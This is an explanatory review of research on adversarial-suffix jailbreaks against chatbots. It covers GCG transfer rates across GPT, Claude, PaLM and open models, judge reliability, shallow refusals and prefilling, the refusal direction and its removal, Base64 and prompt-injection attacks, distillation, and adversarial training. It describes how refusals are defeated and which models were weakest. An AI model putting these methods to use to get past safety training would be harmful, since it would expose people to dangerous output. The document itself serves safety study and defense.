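The "best single suffix" is the one that scored highest on that model in the test, so an attacker who had to pick one suffix beforehand would do worse on average. The "any of the four" figures count a request as answered if at least one suffix worked on it, so they can't be lower than the best single rate. Suppose there are four requests, and one suffix works on requests A and B while another works on B and C. Each suffix has a success rate of 50%, but together they cover 75% of the requests.

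How much the rate rises depends on how far the successes overlap. On GPT-4, the best Vicuna suffix worked on 34.5% of requests, the suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco on 29.1%, and the joined suffix on 24.2%. If these successes were independent of one another, at least one of the three would work on

1 − (0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758) ≈ 65%

of requests, and the remaining Vicuna suffix would push the figure higher still. The measured rate was 46.9%, so the suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. Some requests were easy to get past GPT-4, and others resisted every suffix.

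The result looks different for PaLM-2, where the same calculation gives at least 63% and the measured rate was 66.0%. Luck probably played a larger part, because PaLM-2 gave eight random answers to each prompt, or up to 32 per request across the four suffixes. If all requests were equally easy, a 36.1% success rate over eight answers would correspond to only about 5.4% per answer. PaLM-2's 36.1% and GPT-4's 34.5% therefore reflect quite different levels of resistance, despite being similar.

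In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on the open model Llama-3 as a baseline for their own method. They generated one suffix for each of 50 harmful requests, then tried all 50 suffixes on 50 new requests. On GPT-3.5, the best suffix worked on 20% of the new requests, and at least one of the 50 worked on 70%. On GPT-4o, the best suffix worked on 2%, and the other 49 worked on no additional requests. If each suffix had an independent 2% chance of working on any given request, at least one would have worked on about 64% of them.

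This result has two weaknesses. The 2% rate is one success in 50 requests, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. GCG also succeeded only 2% of the time on Llama-3, so the suffixes were poor even there, though they worked on GPT-3.5.

The success rate over many tries is the relevant one for someone who wants one harmful answer and can keep trying. Comparing two chatbots by this rate is valid only if both faced the same number of tries.

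### Transfer between open models

Outsiders can't see how a company trained a commercial chatbot or what filters it runs, so a failed attack on one is hard to interpret. Open models largely avoid this problem, and Meade, Patel and Reddy tested suffix transfer on 13 of them in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025). Six were safety-trained with RLHF or DPO: two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Gemma, and two versions of Starling. The other seven, which included Vicuna, Guanaco and Koala, had at most learned to refuse from example answers.

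The team repeated the 2023 searches with three sets of surrogate models: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and Vicuna with Guanaco. They made three suffixes with each set. They reported how far a suffix raised the attack success rate above the rate for the plain request, because some open models comply with many harmful requests even without a suffix. They judged the answers with Llama-Guard, a language model that labels answers harmful or harmless. Unlike a check for refusal phrases, it counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains something harmful.

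The average rise was close to zero for all six preference-trained models, whichever surrogates the suffixes came from. The suffixes were tested on the same 25 requests used to find them, which favoured the attacker. Results on the other seven models were mixed. Suffixes found using Vicuna alone worked on Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, and suffixes from two of the three surrogate sets had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat. OpenChat-3.5 resisted the suffixes despite having no preference training for safety. Two other automated attacks, BEAST and AutoDAN, transferred just as unevenly and did particularly badly on the preference-trained models.

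Suffixes found on the preference-trained models themselves did not transfer consistently either. Meade and colleagues tested these because the other surrogates, Vicuna and Guanaco, are easier to break than Llama 2, which might have explained the earlier failures. Suffixes found on the 7B version of Llama 2 Chat failed on the 13B version, and vice versa, although one might expect two sizes of the same model from the same developer to be about as similar as a surrogate and a target can be.

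Some of these failures came from the search rather than from transfer, because the suffixes had little or no effect even on the models they were optimised on. Suffixes optimised on the 13B model raised the attack success rate on that model by only four percentage points on average. Two of the three suffixes optimised on both sizes together drew no harmful answers from either model, even though the search could run for up to 24 hours.

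### Is preference training the reason?

The contrast between the two groups suggests that preference training protects a model but imitation does not. To test this, the researchers fine-tuned several models only on example answers. One imitated the answers of Llama-2-7B-Chat, which resists suffixes well. Another learned from ordinary instructions with 2,000 safety examples mixed in. Both refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained models.

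The fine-tuned models were much weaker under attack. After 100 steps of a search run directly on each model, suffixes had raised the success rate by 40 points or more on these models, and not at all on Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling. The results were similar for transferred suffixes, which the team took from 21 surrogates or sets of surrogates, recording the best result for each target. Koala-7B and the model with the 2,000 safety examples were highly vulnerable, while success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling barely changed. A model can evidently learn to imitate another's refusals without gaining its resistance to suffixes.

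But preference training may not explain the difference. The researchers trained two versions of a small, 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same dataset, one by imitation and one with DPO. Suffixes broke both versions equally fast and about equally often. This is the only comparison in the study that holds the data and the starting model fixed, and it shows no benefit from preference optimisation. Meade and colleagues think the model may have been too small, or the data too limited, for DPO to work properly. They conclude that scale and data may matter too. Llama 2, for example, went through several rounds of human red-teaming.

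Suffixes found on Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5 in 2023, even though OpenAI had trained it with human preferences. Meade and colleagues reproduced that result. The suffixes may have transferred because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies differ in their requests, judges and search lengths, and any of these could in principle explain their different conclusions. Meade and colleagues used a cleaned-up selection of AdvBench requests because the original has many near-duplicates (25 of its requests contain the word "bomb"). Their searches averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in 2023, and the extra steps might have fitted the suffixes too closely to the surrogates.

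To check this, they went back to the 2023 method. They used 25 random AdvBench requests to search for suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco for 500 steps, then tested the suffixes on 388 other requests. They judged the answers by whether they contained refusal phrases, and reported the best of three suffixes for each model. The results were similar to the original ones for Guanaco-7B, MPT-7B-Chat and both sizes of Vicuna. The suffixes still failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, for which the 2023 paper had reported no transfer result.

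Meade and colleagues conclude that their findings differ from the 2023 measurements because they tested a wider range of models, and that the two sets of results do not contradict each other. The original rates were reproducible, but the claim that suffixes transfer reliably between chatbots was too broad. They claim only that GCG does not reliably find suffixes that transfer to preference-trained models, not that no such suffix can exist.

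Later researchers put their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 results in an appendix and drew few conclusions from them, because OpenAI might have patched the models against these suffixes without announcing it, and outsiders don't know what system prompts and filters it uses. The worry about patches is reasonable. Zou and colleagues had shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected their examples to stop working. In the later tests, suffixes still transferred to GPT-3.5 but had little effect on GPT-4, which could reflect better refusal training, a patch or a filter.

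### HarmBench's figures

*HarmBench* used a broader set of requests and the same judge for every attack. Its suffixes came from a single search across two sizes of Vicuna and two of Llama 2. These are the results for its 200 standard requests, which resemble AdvBench's.

| Model | Plain request | With transferred suffix | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 16.5% | 45.6% | 29.1 |
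| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 35.0% | 55.8% | 20.8 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 10.0% | 14.0% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 7.0% | 21.0% | 14.0 |
| Claude 1 | 1.5% | 11.0% | 9.5 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 11.5% | 15.6% | 4.1 |

The ranking is much the same as in 2023, with GPT-3.5 the most vulnerable and Claude 2 the least. The attack succeeded on GPT-4 14.0% of the time, but the plain-request rate indicates that most of those successes would have happened without the suffix. Mazeika and colleagues tested later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than Zou and colleagues did, and used different suffixes, so the lower figure for GPT-4 doesn't show that OpenAI had improved the model.

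The researchers could not switch off the filters in the Claude and Gemini interfaces, so they warn that these models' own resistance can't be measured directly. As far as they knew, OpenAI's interface had no filter, which makes the GPT figures better evidence about training. Those figures show less resistance to the attacks than the Claude and Gemini figures do.

Transferred suffixes did, however, have some effect on the 70B version of Llama 2 Chat, which was not among the surrogates. It complied with none of the standard requests when they were sent plain, but with 15.2% when the suffixes were added. So suffixes can transfer between sizes of a carefully trained model, at least at a low rate. The search for these suffixes included two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna, a combination that Meade and colleagues did not try.

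A model can resist most transferred suffixes and still be vulnerable to other jailbreaks. HarmBench included plain-language attack prompts that one language model had written and refined against GPT-4. They worked on 81.9% of the standard requests to GPT-4 Turbo, about four times the rate for suffixes, but never worked on Claude 2.

### What lenient judges do to these numbers

Mazeika and colleagues compared several judges' decisions with human decisions on a set of answers from their tests. The refusal-phrase list used with AdvBench matched the human decisions 70% of the time, Llama-Guard 67%, a judge based on GPT-4 88%, and HarmBench's own judge 93%.

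The phrase list tends to overcount successful jailbreaks, because it counts any response without a refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense. When the researchers tested it on random harmless paragraphs, it classified only 28% correctly and would have recorded the rest as jailbreaks. This is a particular problem for gibberish suffixes, which can cause a model to write something irrelevant.

Changing the number of tokens that a model may generate could also shift the attack success rate by up to 30%, according to the same study, presumably because a longer answer gives a refusal phrase more chances to appear. Earlier papers had not used a common length, and Mazeika and colleagues describe comparisons across them as effectively meaningless. They fixed the length at 512 tokens.

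The 2023 transfer rates are probably too high for this reason, but it is unclear by how much. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success and noted that deciding this may take human judgement, while Meade and colleagues describe the 2023 judge as a string match. A stricter judge would lower the rates for GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 but probably wouldn't change the order of the models, since HarmBench found a similar order with a better judge.

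Llama-Guard is also an imperfect judge. It classified harmless paragraphs correctly 99% of the time, but Meade and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't assess whether an answer is relevant to the request. They checked 256 of its decisions by hand and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their main result doesn't depend on Llama-Guard, because Llama-2-7B-Chat also resisted transferred suffixes when they judged answers by refusal phrases.

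### Measurements on newer models

Suffixes from later search methods transfer better than GCG's, in some cases much better and to models as recent as OpenAI's first reasoning models, but many studies still test on old models. *SALSA* (November 2026) tests its suffixes on two closed models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and reports 99% success on GPT-3.5 with 100 suffixes per request. With the same number of tries, one version of an earlier method reached 98% on GPT-3.5 but only 22% on GPT-4o. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo for a single suffix found on Vicuna-7B, but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models. GPT-3.5 has been an easy target since 2023, so a high success rate on it is weak evidence of how well an attack works on current chatbots.

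Results for plain GCG on GPT-4-class models vary a lot. Huang and colleagues found success rates of 0% on GPT-4 and 2% on GPT-4o, but *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 17.0% on GPT-4 and 15.5% on GPT-3.5. That paper treats its figures as evidence that the models share a weakness, because GCG had succeeded only 9.0% of the time on Llama 2. However, GPT-4 complied with 10% of HarmBench's standard requests without any suffix, so a transfer rate of 17% may include many requests it would have answered anyway. In *Snare* (2026), transferred suffixes succeeded at most 22% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash.

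*LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) shows the clearest drop between model generations. Transferred GCG suffixes succeeded 31.3% of the time on GPT-4.1, about double the 16.3% for plain requests, but never succeeded on GPT-5. The five other existing attacks tested also failed on GPT-5, including some written in ordinary language, so the model's resistance was not specific to gibberish. The study's new method still succeeded 18.7% of the time on GPT-5.

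GPT-5 differed from GPT-4.1 in many ways, including its reasoning and its training on safe-completions, and it may also have had different filters. The zero result is good evidence that old suffixes no longer work on GPT-5, but it can't be credited to refusal training alone.

Prompt injection provides indirect evidence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapts GCG to attack agents, models that act through tools such as email and calendars. The attacker hides an instruction in a document or message that the agent will read, and surrounds it with optimised tokens. The test program then checks whether the agent carried out the instruction, such as sending an email, so no judge has to interpret an answer.

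On Qwen3-4B, one of the small open models used for the search, these attacks succeeded 24.1% of the time. Attacks found on the small models did not transfer to GPT-5. An attack in which a language model refined its prompts against GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5% of the time. Hofer and colleagues conclude that needing access to the target is still a real barrier to attackers. Their experiment doesn't test refusals, though, because sending an email is harmless in itself and the agent's mistake is to obey the wrong person.

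Transfer can be poor between recent open models too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that suffixes from Qwen very rarely worked on Llama 3.2. *Snare* found that transfer fell sharply even between a model and a copy of it fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights. If such light fine-tuning can disrupt a suffix, the extensive training of a commercial model could easily do the same.

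The introduction to *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a September 2026 CyberScoop interview with Matt Fredrikson, mentions jailbreaks found on small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". Fredrikson co-authored the 2023 suffix paper and now runs the red-teaming company Gray Swan AI. The introduction doesn't name the models or give dates or success rates. Its description fits the 2023 experiments, so it is not evidence that such transfer works on the chatbots of 2026.

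Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, discusses these attacks in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. According to the episode's summary, gibberish attacks still work, but they transfer less well from open models as companies' training methods have grown apart, and attackers have moved towards methods that query the target itself. This agrees with the published results for GPT-5, but it is an expert's impression, given without figures.

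No one has published measurements of how well suffixes transfer to the models behind the leading chatbots of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra used prompts generated by attacker models and don't report results for suffixes separately. To isolate the effect of refusal training, a developer would need to test the same model on transferred suffixes before and after that training, with its filters switched off. No developer has published such a test.

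## Why can a suffix defeat refusal, and why does it carry over?

Refusal training removes little of what a model learned in pre-training. A chatbot that declines to give bomb-making instructions may still be able to write them, so an attacker only has to prevent the refusal. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons this is often possible: competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

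### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that brings them into conflict. In one test, the prompt told GPT-4 to open its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The phrase is harmless by itself, so instruction training favours writing it. A refusal would then be an odd continuation, so pre-training favours answering the request. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven of 32 requests (22%), compared with two (6%) when the prompt asked only for the opening "Hello!". Rules that banned apologies and common refusal words worked on eight requests (25%), while reversing the rules worked on none. These counts are small, but they suggest that the specific wording mattered.

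Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does. For example, GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits, but its refusal training probably included few harmful requests written that way. When Wei and colleagues encoded harmful requests in Base64 and asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 complied with 34% and Claude v1.3 with 38%. A more capable model can be easier to attack. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the encoded text.

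*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues that larger models and more data will not solve the problem by themselves. Refusal training has to cover each new ability a model gains. Competing objectives also remain at any scale, because RLHF rewards safety while penalising drift from the earlier model. Training against particular attacks wasn't enough either. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, but at least one of the 28 attacks worked for each of the 32 requests.

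The study did not test optimised suffixes, but both ideas fit them. GCG searches for text that makes an affirmative opening likely, so the model's tendency to continue plausibly works against its refusal training. The gibberish is also unlike the requests that developers normally use to teach refusals. Part of one suffix that Zou and colleagues found resembles an instruction to start with "Sure", although most of the text they describe is harder to interpret.

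The evidence for the two failure modes is indirect, because Wei and colleagues could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports that compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually, further support mismatched generalisation. But these attacks test behaviour and don't identify what changes inside the model.

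### Refusals a few tokens deep

With open models, researchers can compare a chat model with the base model it came from. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

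An opening like this is enough to make even a model without refusal training look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. Starting its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same words reduced it from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had learned in pre-training that instructions rarely follow an apology, so refusal training could prevent many harmful answers just by making the apology likely.

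To see whether it had taken this shortcut, the researchers took a harmful answer y to each request x and compared the two models' predictions at every position k in the answer:

D_k = KL(π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k)).

Here y_<k is the part of the answer before position k, and the dot stands for the possible next tokens. D_k is large where chat training has changed the prediction a lot. For both Llama and Gemma, D_k was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would.

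The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose training cuts the probability of the opening from 0.5 to 0.0001 but leaves the probability of the rest at 0.9. The model will then almost never give the harmful answer in ordinary use. But if a suffix raises the probability of the opening back to 0.5, the model will give the harmful answer 45% of the time.

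Qi and colleagues confirmed the weakness by writing the start of a harmful answer themselves, an attack called prefilling. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time after five prefilled tokens and 57.0% of the time after 40. They attribute this to a gap in the training data. People who write example answers don't write ones that start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse. In RLHF, the model soon begins nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so it rarely produces a harmful continuation that the reward could penalise.

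To fill the gap, the researchers trained the model on 256 examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. In half of the training cases the refusal came immediately, and in the rest it followed 1 to 100 harmful tokens. The researchers also mixed in ordinary questions with the model's original answers to keep it useful.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
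|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens prefilled | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens prefilled | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The new training made the model only slightly less useful, as its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Because the researchers changed the depth of the refusals and then measured the effect, this is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the training nearly eliminated successful prefilling attacks, while GCG still succeeded almost a fifth of the time, so shallow refusals seem to be only part of why suffixes work. The tests also used existing attacks, and an adaptive attack might have succeeded more often.

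Another experiment supports the same explanation. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. When the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens much more heavily than changes to later tokens, the rate rose only to 4.6%.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also deepens refusals, by training models in stages. Compared with standard DPO, this made the tokens of unsafe answers less likely at virtually every position, and the total effect over the answer was about three times as large.

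A model that complies with a request may still represent it internally as harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that prefilling overcame refusals in four open models but left their internal signal of harm intact. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), this signal can also be recovered deep into a harmful answer by inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn and reading the model's internal state there.

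### The refusal direction

Each layer of a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a simple calculation on these lists yields a direction that controls refusal. It takes the activation at a chosen token near the end of each prompt and computes

r = (mean activation for harmful prompts) − (mean activation for harmless prompts).

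Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two harmful prompts have the activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two harmless prompts have (1, 1) and (3, −1). The means are (5, 4) and (2, 0), and their difference is r = (3, 4). Dividing r by its length, 5, gives the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's score is how far its activation lies along this direction, which is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The prompt at (6, 3) scores 6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 6.0. The other harmful prompt scores 6.4, while the harmless ones score 1.4 and 1.0.

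Separating the two groups does not prove much. As *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) points out, a direction may correlate with harmfulness even if the model does not use it to decide whether to refuse. Arditi and colleagues therefore changed the activations and observed what the model did:

- **Removal.** They subtracted the part of each activation that lies along the direction. In the example, (6, 3) − 6.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, −1.8), which scores zero. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now answered many of them.
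- **Addition.** They added r to the activations for harmless requests. In the example, (1, 1) becomes (4, 5), which is the activation of a harmful prompt. The models began to refuse harmless requests.

These results show that the direction influences refusal, but not that it is the only influence. *Minionese* (2026) describes two later studies, both from 2025, that found a more complicated picture. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing, which fits the finding that a model can comply while still registering harm.

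*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and for lack of ability. The directions differed, but adding any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

Researchers still use the difference of means, though not always between the same groups. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts the model refused with prompts it did not. If harm and refusal have separate directions, the choice of groups could affect which one the calculation finds.

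### What predicts that a suffix will transfer

A suffix changes a model's activations, even though an attacker who can only send text cannot subtract a direction from them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, by Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, tested whether the refusal direction helps explain which suffixes transfer. The researchers used two fairly recent small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and two older ones, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. For each model, they ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, producing 10,000 suffixes. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests for which it had not been optimised, or 990,000 pairs per model. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer between requests within a single model.

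The researchers measured three quantities for each pair. In the example above, suppose a suffix moves a harmful request's activation from (6, 3) to (5, 0).

- **Refusal connectivity** is how far the plain request lies along the refusal direction, here 6.0.
- **Suffix push** is how much the suffix reduces that figure. With the suffix the request scores 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3.0, so the push is 3.0.
- **Orthogonal shift** is the size of the movement in all other directions. The activation moved by (−1, −3), and taking out the part along the refusal direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has length 1.0.

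They expected transfer to be more likely with low connectivity, a large push and a large orthogonal shift. They used a logistic regression to estimate the effect of each quantity while controlling for the other two, and for some requests being easier and some suffixes stronger than others.

| Model | Refusal connectivity | Suffix push | Orthogonal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | −1.29 | 3.05 | 0.29 |
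| Vicuna-13B | −4.85 | 3.45 | −0.78 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −1.38 | 3.61 | −0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.18 (not significant) | 1.06 | 0.53 |

Each figure is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages. For Qwen, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21, which would raise a 1% chance of success to about 18%.

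Suffix push was the strongest predictor for every model except Vicuna, for which connectivity mattered more. Tested by itself, connectivity was significant only for Vicuna. Orthogonal shift is harder to interpret because it was associated with more transfer on all four models when tested by itself, but its effect was negative for Vicuna and Llama 2 in the joint analysis. Suffixes that push harder may also cause larger shifts, in which case the push explains part of the shift's apparent benefit.

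Suffixes transferred slightly more often between similar requests, such as two questions about weapons, but similarity explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others. This makes sense if a successful suffix mainly moves the model away from refusing, whatever the topic.

Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more strongly aligned of the two, so a suffix that can overcome its refusals may be strong enough to overcome Qwen's too. But Qwen was also the easiest of the four models to attack with its own suffixes, so the difference could simply reflect Qwen's weaker resistance. For transfer from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, a larger push and lower connectivity again predicted success. Too few attacks succeeded in the other direction to find any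 significant effect.

These regressions show only correlation, and a link between push and success is not very surprising, since a suffix that stops a model refusing would probably also reduce its activation along the refusal direction. The researchers therefore tried two interventions. First, they reworded requests to change their connectivity. Higher connectivity went with less transfer, as expected, but the correlations were very weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2). Second, they changed the GCG search on Llama 3.2 to favour suffixes with a larger push. Success over 20 requests rose from 1.4% to 2.1% at the best of six settings, but fell below the original rate at two of the others. Both experiments support the account, but the effects are small and neither experiment tested transfer from one model to another.

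### Copying ChatGPT

The refusal direction also doesn't explain why a suffix built on Vicuna should push GPT-3.5 away from refusing. Zou and colleagues suggested that the cause was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, and research on image models had shown that attacks transfer better between a model and its distilled copy than between independent models. This could explain why the attack worked so well on GPT-3.5 and so badly on Claude 2. If so, Claude 2's low attack success rate was partly due to the choice of surrogate, and not only to better refusal training.

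The 2023 results for individual suffixes only partly fit this explanation. The better of the two suffixes found on Vicuna alone worked on 34.3% of requests to GPT-3.5, 2.6% to Claude 1 and none to Claude 2. But it also worked on 31.7% of requests to PaLM-2, a Google model with no obvious link to Vicuna (though PaLM-2 had eight tries per request). The rate for GPT-4 was 34.5%, almost the same as for GPT-3.5, even though GPT-3.5 was the model Vicuna copied.

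A further complication is that the attack success rate against Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6% with the suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco together, although Guanaco was not a copy of Claude. Only one suffix came from that combination, so the increase may be partly luck. Against Claude 2, the rate rose only from zero to 1.8%.

Zou and colleagues also optimised suffixes against LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers. These suffixes had the highest average success on a group of closed models. This shows that the choice of surrogate model matters, but an average over several targets does not show that copying Claude helped against Claude in particular. They wrote that the ultimate test would be to make distilled copies of Claude, GPT-4 and other models and see whether attacks on them improved.

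Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran a similar test on open models in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They trained a student model on a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added refusals the student had generated to keep its safeguards intact. The training data therefore included none of the target's responses to harmful requests.

They did this for three pairs of models from different families. In every pair, jailbreaks that worked on the student transferred better to the target after distillation. This held both for a fixed set of jailbreaks and for GCG suffixes optimised on the student. Distillation also made the two models' internal representations more similar, with one measure rising from 0.28 to 0.42 in the pair that changed most.

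This is the most direct evidence for the distillation explanation, because the researchers created the relationship instead of just observing it. They compared the student with itself before training, so the result does not fully separate the effect of copying the target from the effect of further fine-tuning. The models had 3 to 27 billion parameters, and the experiment can't establish how much of the 2023 result on GPT-3.5 came from Vicuna's training data.

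### Shared features

Distillation cannot fully explain transfer if suffixes also transfer between models that never learned from each other. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed a broader theory, that image classifiers rely on non-robust features. These are patterns that help predict the right label but that a small change to the image can disrupt. Different classifiers learn many of the same patterns from similar data, so an attack on one often works on another. Zou and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for their results, since language models also learn from similar text.

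Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer because models learn similar relationships between inputs and outputs. But attacks on internal representations usually fail to transfer because each model arranges its representations differently.

Suppose, for example, that network A represents an input as (2, 1) and outputs the first number. Network B stores the same two numbers in reverse, as (1, 2), and outputs the second, so both output 2. If an attacker edits the input so that A's representation becomes (0, 1), B's becomes (1, 0), and both outputs fall to 0. Adding (−2, 0) directly to A's representation would also reduce its output to 0, but adding it to B's gives (−1, 2), and B still outputs 2.

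A more general proof covers the case where B's representations are a random rotation of A's. The average effect of the transferred attack, ignoring sign, is then about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the original network, where H is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values, that is about 1.2%.

They used soft prompts to test the idea on language models. Soft prompts are optimised vectors, like those in Zaremba and colleagues' soft-token attack. Those that jailbroke one model almost always failed on others. They transferred consistently only among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, which differed just in their fine-tuning. These models had very similar representations, but they were also alike in almost every other way, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the representations.

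The proof for text attacks assumes that the two networks give the same output for every input, so any text attack must transfer between them. Real chatbots differ in their outputs, so the proof explains why a text suffix can transfer but not how often it will. Gupta and colleagues take their evidence of text transfer between language models from the 2023 suffix paper. In their own tests on models that combine vision and language, transferred text suffixes had success rates from 0% to 100%, with some sign of better transfer between models built on the same language model.

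If shared features are the cause, suffixes should transfer best between models with similar representations. The evidence is mixed. Angell and colleagues compared 20 open models by how much they agreed on which harmless prompts are most alike. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. They tested 33 jailbreak methods, so this result is not specific to suffixes.

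*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) examined GCG suffixes. Within a family of models, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was +0.91. Between families it was −0.34, so more similar models tended to have slightly less transfer. A suffix sent from an open model to a commercial chatbot normally crosses between families, where the theory did worst.

The same team tried to test the cause by training models to represent harmful prompts differently from another model. On the open model Mistral-7B, this cut the success of transferred suffixes from 36% to about 1%. But the training also rewarded movement along the refusal direction. When the researchers left out the part that pushed the representations apart, transfer still fell to zero, but over-refusal of harmless requests rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 under the full training. Separating the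 representations may have helped the model refuse more selectively, but the rest of the training was enough to stop the suffixes.

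## Why did adversarial training not become the standard?

If a suffix works by pushing a model away from refusing, a developer could use adversarial training to teach the model to refuse anyway. Yet the published training methods for chatbots mostly left it out. Researchers usually attribute this to the amount of computation needed to generate text attacks. That was a good explanation in 2023, but it has weakened since then, more than some of the other explanations have.

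### The min-max problem

Adversarial training is a contest between an attacker and a developer. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, give the standard formula:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ T(x)} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is an input, y is the correct response, and f_θ is a model with weights θ. The attacker chooses a change δ from the set of allowed changes, T(x), to maximise the loss L. The developer chooses weights that minimise the average of this worst-case loss over the training data. For a suffix attack, x + δ is the request with the suffix attached.

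Suppose there are only two possible suffixes. Model A has a loss of 0.1 on the plain request, 0.2 with one suffix and 6.0 with the other, while model B has losses of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 in the same order. Training on plain requests favours A, because 0.1 is less than 0.4. Adversarial training favours B, because B's worst loss is 0.7 and A's is 6.0. The result is a model that is more robust to suffixes but slightly worse on the plain request.

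Developers cannot search all of the roughly 10^90 possible 20-token suffixes for the worst one, so they train on those that an attack program finds. This training gives no direct protection against suffixes that the program misses. Training against a weak attack therefore produces a weak defence, but a stronger attack may take too long to run.

A further change is needed for chatbots, because the attacker wants a particular harmful answer and not just any mistake. Xhonneux and colleagues describe a loss with two parts:

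L = −log π(refusal | request + δ) + log π(harmful answer | request + δ).

Minimising the first part makes the refusal more likely under attack, and minimising the second makes the harmful answer less likely.

### What a text attack costs

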